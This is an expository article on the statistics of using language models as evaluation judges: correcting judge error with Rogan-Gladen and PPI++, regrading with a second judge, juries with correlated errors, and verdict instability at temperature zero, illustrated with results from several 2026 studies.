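Crayton then compared the two graders on 300 matched cases, each with the same model and question under every prompt. A prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than a neutral prompt when graded by the scorer, but only 2.3 points more when graded by the reference rater, with an interval that included zero. Relative to the reference rater, the scorer overstated the effect by 7.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8). Two other comparisons had the same direction under both graders, though one shrank from 11.3 points with the scorer to 7.0 with the reference rater. The reference rater was itself a language model, Mistral Large 3, so the study measures disagreement between two automatic graders, and people might have agreed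 with either.

High agreement with people doesn't rule out such errors. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports simulations in which significance tests on raw judge scores often found differences that didn't exist. When judges rated outputs on a scale, the risk of these false positives was greatest at agreement levels of about 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually describe as almost perfect. This is probably because a judge with little random error produces narrow intervals, so even a small bias becomes statistically significant. For pass/fail verdicts, a higher kappa reduced false positives but did not eliminate them.

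### The Rogan-Gladen correction

One way to use human labels is to estimate the judge's error rates from them and then solve the first equation for *p*. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges:

estimated true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / *J*

For System A under the original grader, this gives (0.75 + 0.55 − 1) / 0.50 = 0.60, the true figure.

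The correction needs a calibration set, a sample of outputs with both trusted labels and the judge's verdicts. The set must include correct outputs, to estimate sensitivity, and incorrect ones, to estimate specificity. It doesn't need the same proportion of correct outputs as the benchmark, so an analyst can reuse old labels or collect more of one kind. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each, then using the remaining labels to estimate whichever error rate contributes more uncertainty.

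Their formula for that uncertainty, leaving out small-sample adjustments, makes the weakness of the method visible. With *n* outputs graded by the judge, and a calibration set of *m*₁ correct and *m*₀ incorrect outputs, the variance of the estimate is:

[ *o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + *p*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *p*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ ] / *J*²

Here *o* is the observed pass rate, *Se* is sensitivity and *Sp* is specificity. Grading more outputs shrinks only the first term. Dividing by *J*² makes the standard error ten times as large when *J* is 0.1.

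Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They used 10% of the human votes for calibration and the other 90% to establish the true win rates of six chatbots. GPT-4.1-mini's raw verdicts were biased for all six. The correction brought the average bias close to zero. Across repeated random splits of the data, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate chatbots with similar win rates.

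Averaging the human labels alone might give a better estimate than using them to correct a judge. Lee and colleagues compare the two approaches using the same number of human labels. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, their condition implies that both must be at least 85% before the judge can improve on the human average. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

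The correction also fails if the judge's error rates in the calibration set differ from those on the benchmark, for example because the benchmark's answers are longer. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for short and long answers in that case. The same problem arises when an analyst calibrates the judge on one system and applies the result to another. If both systems share one calibration, the corrected difference is the observed difference divided by J, so the correction cannot fix a wrong sign. In Schultzberg's example, it would change the difference from −0.25 to −0.29. Using the new version's own sensitivity of 87% gives the correct rate for that version, (0.583 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.82 = 0.65.

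### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, starts with the human labels and uses the judge to make them more precise. For a pass rate, the refined version called PPI++ is:

estimate = human pass rate on the labelled outputs + *λ* × (judge's pass rate on the unlabelled outputs − judge's pass rate on the labelled outputs)

Suppose the invented benchmark has 10,000 items and experts label a random sample of 50 of A's outputs. They pass 32, or 64%. The judge passes 78% of the same 50 but only 75% of the rest, which suggests that the 50 happened to be slightly better than average. With a *λ* of 0.64, the estimate becomes 64 + 0.64 × (75 − 78), or about 62%.

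The weight *λ* controls how much the judge influences the estimate. At 0 the estimate uses only the human labels, and at 1 it is the original form of prediction-powered inference. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) gives the value that makes the estimate most precise. It is the covariance of the human and judge verdicts, divided by the product of the variance of the judge's verdicts and (1 + *n*/*N*), where *n* is the number of labelled outputs and *N* the number of unlabelled ones. A judge whose verdicts carry no information gets a weight of zero, so with enough labels PPI++ does no worse than the human labels alone.

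The two corrections can differ a lot in precision. The table assumes 200 randomly chosen labels for System A and a judge that has graded so many outputs that only the labels limit precision.

| 95% interval for A's true pass rate | Human labels alone | Rogan-Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original grader (J = 0.50) | ±6.8 points | ±9.9 points | ±5.6 points |
| Stricter grader (J = 0.80) | ±6.8 points | ±5.2 points | ±4.1 points |

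With the original grader, Rogan-Gladen does worse than using the human labels alone. PPI++ does modestly better than the human labels alone with either grader. Arawjo recommends using a judge this way if the squared correlation between its scores and the human labels is at least 0.4. At 0.4, each human label is worth about one and a half labels used without the judge. Below 0.2, the judge is too poor to be worth using.

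PPI++ is more precise but has stricter requirements for the labels. The labelled outputs must be a random sample from the system under evaluation. Suppose instead that 75% of the labelled outputs are correct but only 50% of the others are, and that the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. The judge passes 75% of the labelled outputs and 60% of the others. With *λ* at 1, PPI++ estimates 75 + (60 − 75) = 60%, which is 10 points too high, while Rogan-Gladen gives the correct 50%. PPI++ can also perform badly with very few labels, and Arawjo's software does not run it with fewer than 15.

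To compare two systems, an analyst can have people label both systems' outputs on the same random items and apply the formula to the difference on each item. Differential judge error then causes no bias, because the analyst uses the labelled items to measure how far the difference in judge scores departs from the difference in human labels. This method needs a new set of labels for every system, while Rogan-Gladen with shared calibration does not.

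A judge's error rates may also vary from item to item, for example with difficulty. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), which compares the two kinds of correction, lists this as an open problem. The stratified form of PPI++ by Fisch and colleagues partly addresses it when the analyst can divide the items into groups in advance. The analyst computes a PPI++ estimate for each group, with a separate *λ*, and averages the estimates, weighting each by its group's share of the benchmark. This gives the judge more influence in groups where it is reliable. The analyst can also collect more human labels in groups where the difference between human and judge verdicts varies most.

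Fisch and colleagues used the automatic grader's scores to divide a dataset of multilingual summaries into ten groups. With the stratified method, 300 human ratings gave about the same precision as 600 human ratings without the grader. The gain disappears if the groups are alike, and this form of the method requires the analyst to choose the groups before collecting the human ratings.

### Two subjects from MMLU-Pro

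Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested these corrections on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. Two larger models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw the reasoning without the final answer letter and judged whether it led to the right answer. Fiedler took the correct labels from the answer key and used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for the comparison.

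Gemma 3's true lead in biology was 4.8 points (76.6% against 71.8%). In mathematics the two models were almost tied. The table gives each method's estimate of Gemma 3's lead, in percentage points.

| | Biology, Mistral Large | Biology, Gemma 4 | Mathematics, Mistral Large | Mathematics, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Raw judge verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 | −4.6 | −3.8 |
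| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −21.8 | −8.9 | −5.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 | −6.6 | −3.7 | −0.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 | +13.7 | −0.9 | −0.8 |

In biology, both judges put the wrong model ahead by a wide margin, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. The main cause was a gap in sensitivity: Gemma 4 passed 97.5% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. Its specificity was also lower for Gemma 3, at 43.5% against 55.3% for Qwen. Putting these rates into the formula for differential error gives +2.5 points from the true difference, −17.5 from the sensitivity gap and +2.8 from the specificity gap, for a total of about −12, close to the −11.5 that Fiedler observed. Self-preference can't explain this, since Gemma 4 was harsher on the model from its own family. Mistral Large had almost the same gap in sensitivity, so the agreement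 between the two judges was no evidence that they were right.

Shared calibration made the error worse. Fiedler applied the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers to both models, as an evaluator might do to avoid labelling a new model's outputs. This divided the already wrong difference by a J well below 1, enlarging it from −11.5 to −21.8 points. Separate calibration removed this bias, but the judges' J on Gemma 3's answers was 0.09 and 0.18, so the estimates were nearly useless. With Mistral Large as the judge, the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points.

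PPI++ recovered the right sign but overshot by about 9 or 10 points. Its interval with Gemma 4 as the judge (4.2 to 22.4) barely included the true difference, and its interval with Mistral Large missed it. When Fiedler doubled the number of labels, the estimates stayed at 14.2 and 13.3, and both intervals narrowed and missed the true difference. With such weak judges, PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled questions, and Gemma 3 probably did better on those than on the rest.

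The mathematics results look less dramatic but may be more relevant to leaderboards, where many systems are nearly tied. The judges were much better here, with J between 0.40 and 0.67, but their raw verdicts still gave Qwen a statistically significant lead that didn't exist, and shared calibration enlarged it. The PPI++ estimates were within about a point of the true difference, with intervals that included zero. When two systems are this close, even a small difference in how the judge grades them can change which one appears to be ahead.

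A judge can get the difference between two models right by coincidence. In law, Mistral Large's raw verdicts put Gemma 3 ahead by 2.5 points, almost exactly the true 2.6, but only because the judge substantially overestimated both models by nearly equal amounts and the errors canceled. With Gemma 4 as the judge, the raw difference was −4.0.

Fiedler also ran simulations to test how reliable shared calibration is. One system was truly 5 points better, and the judge's J was 0.30 on the weaker system. As the judge's J on the better system rose above 0.30, the shared Rogan-Gladen correction became steadily more biased. Once the gap in J reached 0.30, the correction was more biased than the raw verdicts, and its intervals contained the truth less often. The gap had much less effect on PPI++ with separate labels.

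### What the labelled sample must contain

Testing for differential error requires human labels on outputs from both systems, preferably for the same items. Labels for one system can't show how the judge errs on the other, which is why shared calibration did not detect the differential error in biology.

The analyst should choose the items to label at random, or with known probabilities that the analysis accounts for. Labelling the hardest cases, or those on which two judges disagree, is a good way to find errors but gives the wrong error rates. Crayton drew one sample that favoured difficult responses and another that was balanced. In the neutral condition, the reference rater confirmed 67% of the unsupported claims that the scorer flagged in the first sample and 96% in the second.

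The labeled sample also needs enough correct and enough incorrect outputs from each system. If a system is right 90% of the time, 200 random labels include only about 20 incorrect outputs for estimating specificity. According to Crayton's planning calculations, about 20 such outputs per condition are enough to detect a gap as large as the one between 3% and 33%. Detecting a 10-point gap between error rates of 20% and 30% takes about 292. For an 80% chance of detecting the 2.6-point gap that erased the effect in Schultzberg's example, a standard calculation gives about 2,300 correct outputs from each version. Few evaluators will label that many, so they usually can't rule out differential error as the explanation for a difference of one or two points between systems.

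The human labels must also be accurate. Annotators shouldn't know which system wrote an output or what the judge decided, and at least two should label part of the sample independently. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if the human labels contain errors, the estimated sensitivity and specificity measure the judge's agreement with the annotator, which may be quite different from its accuracy. Suppose 60% of outputs are correct, and the judge and the annotator each make independent mistakes on 10% of them. The judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, but they would appear to be 84% and 79%. An analyst can correct for this if the annotator's error rates are known and the mistakes really are independent. But the same outputs may well mislead both people and language models, in which case the correction fails.

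With such a sample, the analyst can estimate sensitivity and specificity separately for each system. Fiedler recommends comparing J between the systems, but that comparison alone can miss a harmful difference. For example, a judge might have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% on one system, and 95% and 75% on another. J is 0.70 for both, but the judge accepts 5 percentage points more of both the correct and the incorrect outputs from the second system, which adds 5 points to that system's score. Something similar happened in engineering, another of Fiedler's subjects. The interval for the difference in J included zero, but Mistral Large's specificity was 16 points lower for Gemma 3 than for Qwen, and its scores showed a 9.3-point lead for Gemma 3 when the true lead was 1.2.

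A more direct test is to calculate the effect twice on the labelled items, once from the judge's verdicts and once from the human labels, and subtract one from the other. The difference includes both the gaps in sensitivity and specificity and the shrinkage from J, so it measures the total distortion. Its confidence interval should come from resampling whole items, keeping each item's outputs and verdicts together, as in the paired bootstrap. An interval that includes zero is reassuring only if it is narrow compared with the effect. If it runs from −6 to +6 points, the labels can't show whether a 4-point lead is real.

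## Grading the same outputs with a different judge

Re-grading the stored outputs with a second model is the most direct way to find out how much a result depends on the judge. The instructions, the rubric, any reference answers, the settings and the code that turns the judge's text into a score stay the same. The second judge should not see which system wrote an output or what the first judge decided. Storing a hash of each output (a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes) lets the analyst confirm that both judges graded the same text.

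### Comparing paired verdicts

With pass/fail verdicts, each output falls into one of four groups: both judges pass it, both fail it, only the first passes it, or only the second does. If one of the last two groups is much larger than the other, one judge is stricter. The analyst then recomputes the effect and the ranking from each judge's scores.

In the invented science benchmark, System A's lead over System B was 10 points and statistically significant under the original grader, and 6 points and not significant under the stricter one. That difference in significance doesn't establish that the graders disagree about the lead. Suppose the stricter grader fails 17 of A's original passes and 13 of B's, and that on nine items both systems lose a pass. The difference between A and B then drops by one on eight items and rises by one on four. The lead shrinks by 4 points, but the paired interval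 for that change runs from −10.8 to 2.8, so a different sample of items might have shown no change. To find out whether the choice of judge affects the lead, an analyst should compute this interval, and not just check whether both results are significant.

### Rankings that held

The largest judge substitution discussed here produced almost no change. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. Their main judge, GPT-5.4, was also one of the ten models, so they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 re-grade the stored answers of every model except Sonnet itself. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of 437,508 verdicts, with a kappa of 0.99, and no model's score moved by more than 0.22 points. The rank correlation was 0.98, which for nine models without ties corresponds to one pair of neighbours swapping places. GPT-5.4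 and GPT-OSS, both from OpenAI, scored about 0.2 points higher under the OpenAI judge, while most of the others scored slightly lower, as one would expect from family preference, but these differences are too small to matter.

Judging these outputs was easy. About 85% of the verdicts concerned multiple-choice questions, and the prompt included the correct answer, so the judge only had to identify which option the model had finally chosen. Berriche and colleagues also looked at the roughly 52,000 harder cases, in which GPT-5.4 found no final answer or disagreed with a simple rule for extracting one. The two judges still agreed on 98% of those. Two people checked 120 of the hard cases and found GPT-5.4 right on 113.

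Judges have more to decide in *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI agents can carry out the next step in a real research project. Each task has a checklist of about 16 items, such as whether a repaired program still follows the method in the original paper. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash graded the same work on 9,874 checklist items and agreed on 92.8% of them (kappa 0.72). Qwen was more lenient, passing 88% of the items, while DeepSeek passed 82%. Of the 715 disagreements, 648 were items that Qwen passed and DeepSeek failed.

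The agreement looks high partly because most items pass. Both judges failed only 61% of the 1,831 items that at least one of them failed, so a researcher using the verdicts to find faulty work would get a noticeably different list from each judge.

The ranking of models changed less. On 20 tasks graded by three judges, the rank correlations between judges were 0.93 to 0.96 for seven models, which is what one or two swaps between neighbouring models would produce. GPT-6.1-Sol came first with all three judges. These rankings used the average share of checklist items passed. When Lin and colleagues ranked models by the share of tasks on which every item passed, the average correlation between judges fell from 0.95 to 0.90. This is unsurprising because a single changed verdict can turn a completed task into a failed one. The 20 tasks were not a random sample of the benchmark, so the correlations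 may differ on the rest.

*Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* (Ding, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI systems can keep track of a company project from its chats, meetings and documents. Code grades 16 of the 18 question types, and a GPT-5.6 model grades the other two. The researchers regraded the answers to 58 questions of those two types with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The table gives the scores for one of the two types, which asks for a summary of what a project team has done and what remains.

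| System | GPT judge | Claude judge | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the relevant documents and a record of the project's state | 84.5 | 75.3 | 9.2 |
| Claude Code, an agent that searches the files itself | 54.7 | 39.4 | 15.3 |
| Model given only the relevant documents | 49.8 | 36.7 | 13.1 |
| Model given the whole project history | 47.1 | 33.0 | 14.1 |
| Simpler search agent | 36.5 | 27.2 | 9.3 |

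The systems rank in the same order under both judges, though every score is much lower under Claude. Ding and colleagues describe the drop as similar across systems and conclude that the gaps remain. The largest gap did, at 48.0 points with one judge and 48.1 with the other. But the whole-history model's lead over the simpler search agent shrank from 10.6 to 5.8 points, and Claude Code's lead over the same agent shrank from 18.2 to 12.2. There are only 28 questions of this type, so some of that may be chance. Family preference would also have made Claude Code's lead larger under the Claude judge, but it was larger under the GPT judge.

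Companies sometimes run this check on benchmarks that include their own products. Microsoft built *FORCE-Bench* (Pauli, Panda and colleagues, 2026) to evaluate AI agents on financial work. Its own Finance Agent came first with an overall score of 0.80 out of 1, against 0.67 for the best general-purpose system. To see whether the judge, GPT-5.2, had put the weakest competitor, Claude Haiku 4.5, at a disadvantage, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 regrade Haiku's answers. GPT-5.2 was usually stricter, by 0.10 to 0.13 on clarity but only 0.04 on accuracy. Haiku trailed the Finance Agent on accuracy by 0.41 to 0.77, so a difference of 0.04 can't explain the gap.

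Pauli and colleagues go further and say that the ranking of the systems is robust to the choice of judge. Their check can't establish this, because Opus graded only Haiku's answers. It shows how similarly the two judges order those answers, and even that varied a lot. The rank correlation was 0.94 for accuracy but about zero for citations on one type of task, where nearly all the scores were close to the maximum. On clarity, the Finance Agent led GPT-5.5 by 0.09, which is less than the difference between the two judges on Haiku's answers. If Opus gave higher scores than the other judge to the general-purpose systems but not to the Finance Agent, that lead could disappear. Having Opus grade all the systems would show whether the ranking holds.

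### Effects that changed

An agent skill is a package of instructions and reference material that an AI agent can load for a particular kind of job. *Evaluating Agent Skills for Version-Specific Plugin Migration* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured whether one such skill improved GLM-5.3-Flash's advice on updating software plugins. The model wrote 64 reports on 16 tasks, half with the skill and half without. A judge from the same model family scored them against a rubric. Because a judge might favour its own family's work, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 re-grade every report with the same rubric and prompt.

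| Judge | Without skill | With skill | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash (original) | 93.83 | 98.75 | 4.92 (0.31 to 10.86) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.19 | 97.81 | 10.63 (3.44 to 19.14) |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.28 | 99.38 | 6.09 (1.56 to 11.09) |

The skill raised the average score under all three judges, but the gain was more than twice as large with Claude as with the original judge. Claude differed from the original judge on only 27 of the 328 rubric decisions. It gave less credit on 26 of them, and 23 of those were for reports written without the skill. This lowered the average by 6.6 points without the skill but by only 0.9 points with it. GPT-5.5 differed on 14 decisions, giving more credit on some and less on others, so its estimate of the gain was closer to the original.

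Claude's result has at least two possible explanations. The original judge may have missed real faults in the reports written without the skill, in which case the true gain is larger than 4.92. Or Claude may have been harsher on those reports for some other reason. The researchers removed the labels that showed which reports used the skill, but 18 of the 32 reports written with it mention it in their own text, so a judge could often tell. The benchmark had little room to show a gain, since half the tasks scored 100 with and without the skill under the original judge. The average therefore depended on a few grading decisions, and one task contributed more than half of the original gain.

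Researchers also use language models to grade human writing, and there too the choice of grader can change the result. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, reanalysed a large randomised trial of a reading programme in American elementary schools. Trained people had scored the children's argumentative essays, and the programme had improved the scores by a standardised effect size of 0.44. When eight language models each graded the same essays, the same statistical model gave effects between 0.19 and 0.35. Every estimate was positive and statistically significant, so the conclusion that the programme works did not depend on the grader. But the largest of the eight estimates was 84% higher than the smallest, a difference that would matter to a school district weighing the programme's benefit against its cost.

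Choosing the grader that best matched the human scores would not have recovered the human estimate. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest correlation with the human raters, at 0.73, but produced a modest effect. Gemma 3 27B, with a correlation of 0.65, came closest to the original 0.44. A grader can correlate well with human raters across all the essays and still underrate one group, and the same kind of differential error can reverse a comparison between two AI systems. The direction of the effect changed with some models in the second study that Yang and Wang reanalysed, on how Russian state television reports economic news. The original study found that the broadcasts were more likely to give officials credit for good news. Some of the models reproduced this finding, while results from others suggested that the broadcasts were more likely to blame officials for bad news.

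Changing the judge can also reverse the effect of a change in its instructions. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, tried nine ways of prompting four judges on fixed texts in 27 languages, producing more than a million scores. Translating the instructions from English into the language of the text raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 on a five-point scale and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. Part of this difference may be due to Gemma's baseline, since it gave unusually low scores with the plain English instructions and higher scores with the other prompts.

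Across all the data, the choice of judge accounted for 8.7% of the variation in scores and the choice of prompt for 1.2%. The interaction between the two accounted for another 5.6%, meaning that a prompt's effect depended on the judge. When Mehrabi and colleagues ranked the prompts by the scores they produced, the average correlation between judges was 0.46 for translations into widely used languages such as French and German. It was 0.04 for languages with few digital resources, such as Yoruba and Wolof, and mostly negative for summaries. Most of the texts were good human-written references, which left little room for scores to differ, so the correlations might be higher on texts of more varied quality. Still, a prompt that raises scores with one judge may well lower them with another.

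### Changing the judge and the procedure together

Comparing two judges isolates the effect of the judge only if both work under the same conditions. In the plugin study, the original judge graded each report in a separate request. Claude graded the reports in 16 sessions of four, none containing two reports on the same task. GPT-5.5 graded all 64 in a single session. A judge that has just read several strong reports may grade the next one more harshly, or may reuse an earlier interpretation of the rubric. The gap between Claude's 10.63 and GPT's 6.09 could therefore come from the models, the sessions or both. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that they ran each judge only once, so they can't say how much the estimates would vary if the same judge graded the reports again.

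*ARE-bench* has a milder version of the problem. The DeepSeek and Qwen judges received matching inputs, but the scores from the third judge, GLM, came from an earlier round of grading, so Lin and colleagues treat them only as a reference. Only the comparison between DeepSeek and Qwen isolates the choice of judge.

If the procedure has to change along with the judge, the analyst can separate the two effects with one additional run, in which the old judge grades the outputs under the new procedure. The difference between the old judge's two sets of scores measures the effect of changing the procedure, and the difference between the old and new judges' scores under the new procedure measures the effect of changing the model. In the plugin study, GLM would have had to grade the 64 reports in sessions of four, and again in one long session.

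### What separates the stable results from the unstable ones

Results are more stable across judges when the judge only has to compare an answer with a reference than when it has to rate the answer's quality. The best evidence comes from studies in which the same two judges did both. In PULSE, the judges' scores differed by 9 to 15 points when they rated summaries, but by at most 1.4 points for any system when they only had to decide whether two descriptions referred to the same change in a document. In FORCE-Bench, the judges were much closer on whether an answer matched the company's financial records than on whether it was clear.

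How evenly the disagreements are spread across the systems also matters. Claude and the original judge agreed on 91.8% of decisions in the plugin study, almost the same as the 92.8% in *ARE-bench*. But nearly all of Claude's changes affected one side of the comparison, and the effect more than doubled. An overall agreement rate doesn't show this, so the analyst needs to count disagreements separately for each system or condition, and in each direction.

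Large leads are more likely than small ones to survive a change of judge. When the judge changes, one system's lead over another changes by the difference between the changes in their scores. In PULSE, scores dropped by between 9.2 and 15.3 points, so no lead could change by more than 6.1 points, and leads of 18 or 48 points could not have reversed. The model with only the relevant documents kept its 2.7-point lead over the one with the whole history because their scores happened to drop by similar amounts.

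Rankings often look robust partly because most of these studies ranked five to nine systems that differed widely in ability, and even a mediocre judge can usually tell the best from the worst. A high rank correlation across such a group gives little assurance about the order of the top two systems on a leaderboard, which may be only a point apart.

Finally, the second judge should be as independent of the first as possible. Two versions of the same model are likely to share training data and tendencies, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a result is robust. The main substitutions described here all used judges from different developers, which is a sensible minimum but doesn't guarantee independence. In Fiedler's biology comparison, judges from Mistral and Google both put the wrong model ahead.

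### What agreement and disagreement can prove

When two judges disagree on a pass/fail verdict that has a right answer, exactly one of them is wrong. DeepSeek and Qwen disagreed on 7.2% of the checklist items, so their error rates must add up to at least 7.2%, and the worse judge must be wrong on at least 3.6% of the items. The disagreement rate doesn't set a maximum for their errors, because both judges may be wrong on any item where they agree.

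In the plugin study, one report proposed a function to stop a program from reading files outside a permitted folder, and the original judge gave it full credit for that criterion. Liu and colleagues ran the function and found that it accepted the parent folder, which it should have blocked. The original judge had given full credit on every criterion about safety and boundaries, with and without the skill, so a reader who saw only those scores would have had reason to think the advice was safe.

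Disagreement does not show which judge is wrong either, and the stricter judge is not always right. In another report, an answer advised fixing a program that wouldn't exit by shutting down a component explicitly. The judge gave only partial credit because the rubric required a different fix. When the researchers rebuilt a small version of the program, the explicit shutdown worked as long as the surrounding software carried it out. The rubric was narrower than the task, so a judge that applied it faithfully marked down advice that could have solved the problem.

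An analyst can use human labels to determine which of two judges is more accurate, and needs them only for the items on which the judges disagree. On every other item the judges are either both right or both wrong, so those items don't affect the difference in accuracy. In *ARE-bench*, that would mean labelling at most 715 items instead of 9,874. If people sided with DeepSeek on 500 of the 715 and with Qwen on 215, DeepSeek would be more accurate by 285 items, or 2.9 percentage points. Labelling a random sample of the disagreements would give an estimate of this difference with less work. The analyst can't calculate either judge's own error rates from labels on the disagreements alone.

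### Juries and correlated errors

If no single judge is trustworthy, an evaluator can use several, called a jury or panel. The jury's score is usually the average of the judges' scores or, for pass/fail verdicts, the majority vote. This reduces the influence of any one judge's quirks. In the plugin study, averaging the three judges' scores gave a gain of 7.21 points, with an interval from 1.98 to 13.46.

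That 7.21 is the average of the three separate gains, 4.92, 10.63 and 6.09. When a jury averages scores, its effect is always the average of its members' effects. Averaging partly cancels biases in opposite directions, but it does not reduce a bias that all the judges share.

How much a jury helps with the remaining errors depends on how strongly those errors are correlated. Suppose each of *k* judges makes errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is *r*. The jury's average is then as precise as the average of this many fully independent judges:

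effective number of judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With a correlation of 0.5, three judges are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and nine judges are equivalent to 1.8. At this correlation, no number of judges is equivalent to more than two independent ones, because the formula's value never exceeds 1/*r*.

Majority votes have the same limitation. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If the judges are instead all right or all wrong together on half the items, and err independently on the other half, the majority is right 84.8% of the time, which halves its advantage over a single judge.

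Real models make many of the same mistakes. Yang and Wang compared models' answers on MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice test that Fiedler also used. If two models each answered 70% of the questions correctly and their errors were independent, they would disagree on at least 42% of the questions. Among the models that scored above 60%, pairs disagreed on only 16% to 38%. Some of these models were probably more accurate than 70%, which would also reduce disagreement, but the lower rates are hard to explain unless the models tended to fail on the same questions. This is partly because some questions are harder for all models. The test measured errors in answering questions, and models' errors as judges may overlap to a different degree.

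The cybersecurity audit shows that a majority of models can often be wrong when it disagrees with the answer key. Berriche and colleagues flagged questions on which most of the models disagreed with the key, and used an automated checker with web search to examine 998 of them. The checker found the key wrong in 24% of these cases and right in 65%, with the rest unresolved. A jury that overruled the key whenever most of its members disagreed with it would have introduced far more errors than it corrected.

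The same audit gives a rough estimate of how often two judges share an error. The human check of 120 hard cases found GPT-5.4 wrong on 5.8%. With the two kinds of hard case weighted equally, as in that sample, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 disagreed on about 3.7%. These disagreements are too few to account for all of GPT-5.4's errors, so Claude must have made the same mistake in at least a third of those errors. The estimate rests on seven errors and could easily be off, but it suggests that judges from different developers can make the same mistakes even on the simple task of reading off a final answer.

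Adding a judge from another developer is likely to help more than adding another model from the same family as a judge already on the jury, though neither removes the need for human labels. If the jury includes judges from the same family as a system being evaluated, the analyst can recompute that system's score without them.

A jury's result should also appear alongside its members' results, since an average can conceal how much they differ. Translated instructions had opposite effects on the judges Gemma 3 (+0.83) and Aya Expanse (−0.32). Averaging the two would give an increase of about 0.26, which describes neither judge. Similarly, the interval around the plugin study's 7.21 reflects the choice of tasks but treats the three judges as fixed, so it doesn't indicate how the gain might change with a different jury.

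## Rerunning, rewording or updating the same judge

Each judge in the plugin study graded the reports only once. Claude disagreed with the original judge 27 times, but the original judge might also have changed some of those grades on a second attempt.

An unchanged rerun is the baseline for judging the effect of any change to a judge. The share of verdicts that change on such a rerun is the judge's test-retest disagreement. If new instructions change 10% of the verdicts, that result is hard to interpret until the evaluator knows whether a rerun with the old instructions changes 1% or 9%.

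### Why temperature zero is not enough

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then picking one. The temperature setting controls how random the pick is. At zero the model always picks the most probable word, so the same input should always produce the same verdict, but it often doesn't when a company hosts the model for many customers.

The likely cause is rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A hosted model processes many customers' requests together, and the order of its calculations can depend on which other requests arrive at that moment and which hardware handles them. The differences are tiny, but when two words are almost equally probable, they can change which one the judge picks, and everything it writes afterwards may then differ. *Pinned and Still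 Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) lists mechanisms like these as probable causes but does not test them. Louise Yorke's *Behind Aggregate Scores* cites one piece of supporting evidence, a 2024 study by Schroeder and Wood-Doughty that found no variation at temperature zero when open-weight judges ran locally.

### How often verdicts flip

Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero on the stored answers of ten models. The table gives the share of run pairs that disagreed on an item, averaged over all items. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, the judge compared each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. On MT-Bench, it scored each answer separately, and a flip there means that two runs differed on which of two models did better on a question.

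| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | not completed | 14.7% |

Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

Most of this variation did not carry over to the rankings. Gemini's top one, three and five were the same in every run, although two Llama models with win rates of 39.6% and 39.3% swapped places in four of the ten runs. Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard changed in more than half of the pairs of runs. Even Haiku, which almost never changed a verdict, had a different top five in at least 36% of the pairs, because two models were nearly tied for fifth place. A ranking's stability depends on the gaps between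 the systems as well as on the judge.

Rerunning the judge doesn't resolve most of these near-ties. With Gemini as the judge, six of the nine pairs of neighbours on Arena-Hard were too close to separate statistically. When Ayyagari removed the judge's run-to-run variation from the calculation, the number was still six, because the benchmark had too few prompts.

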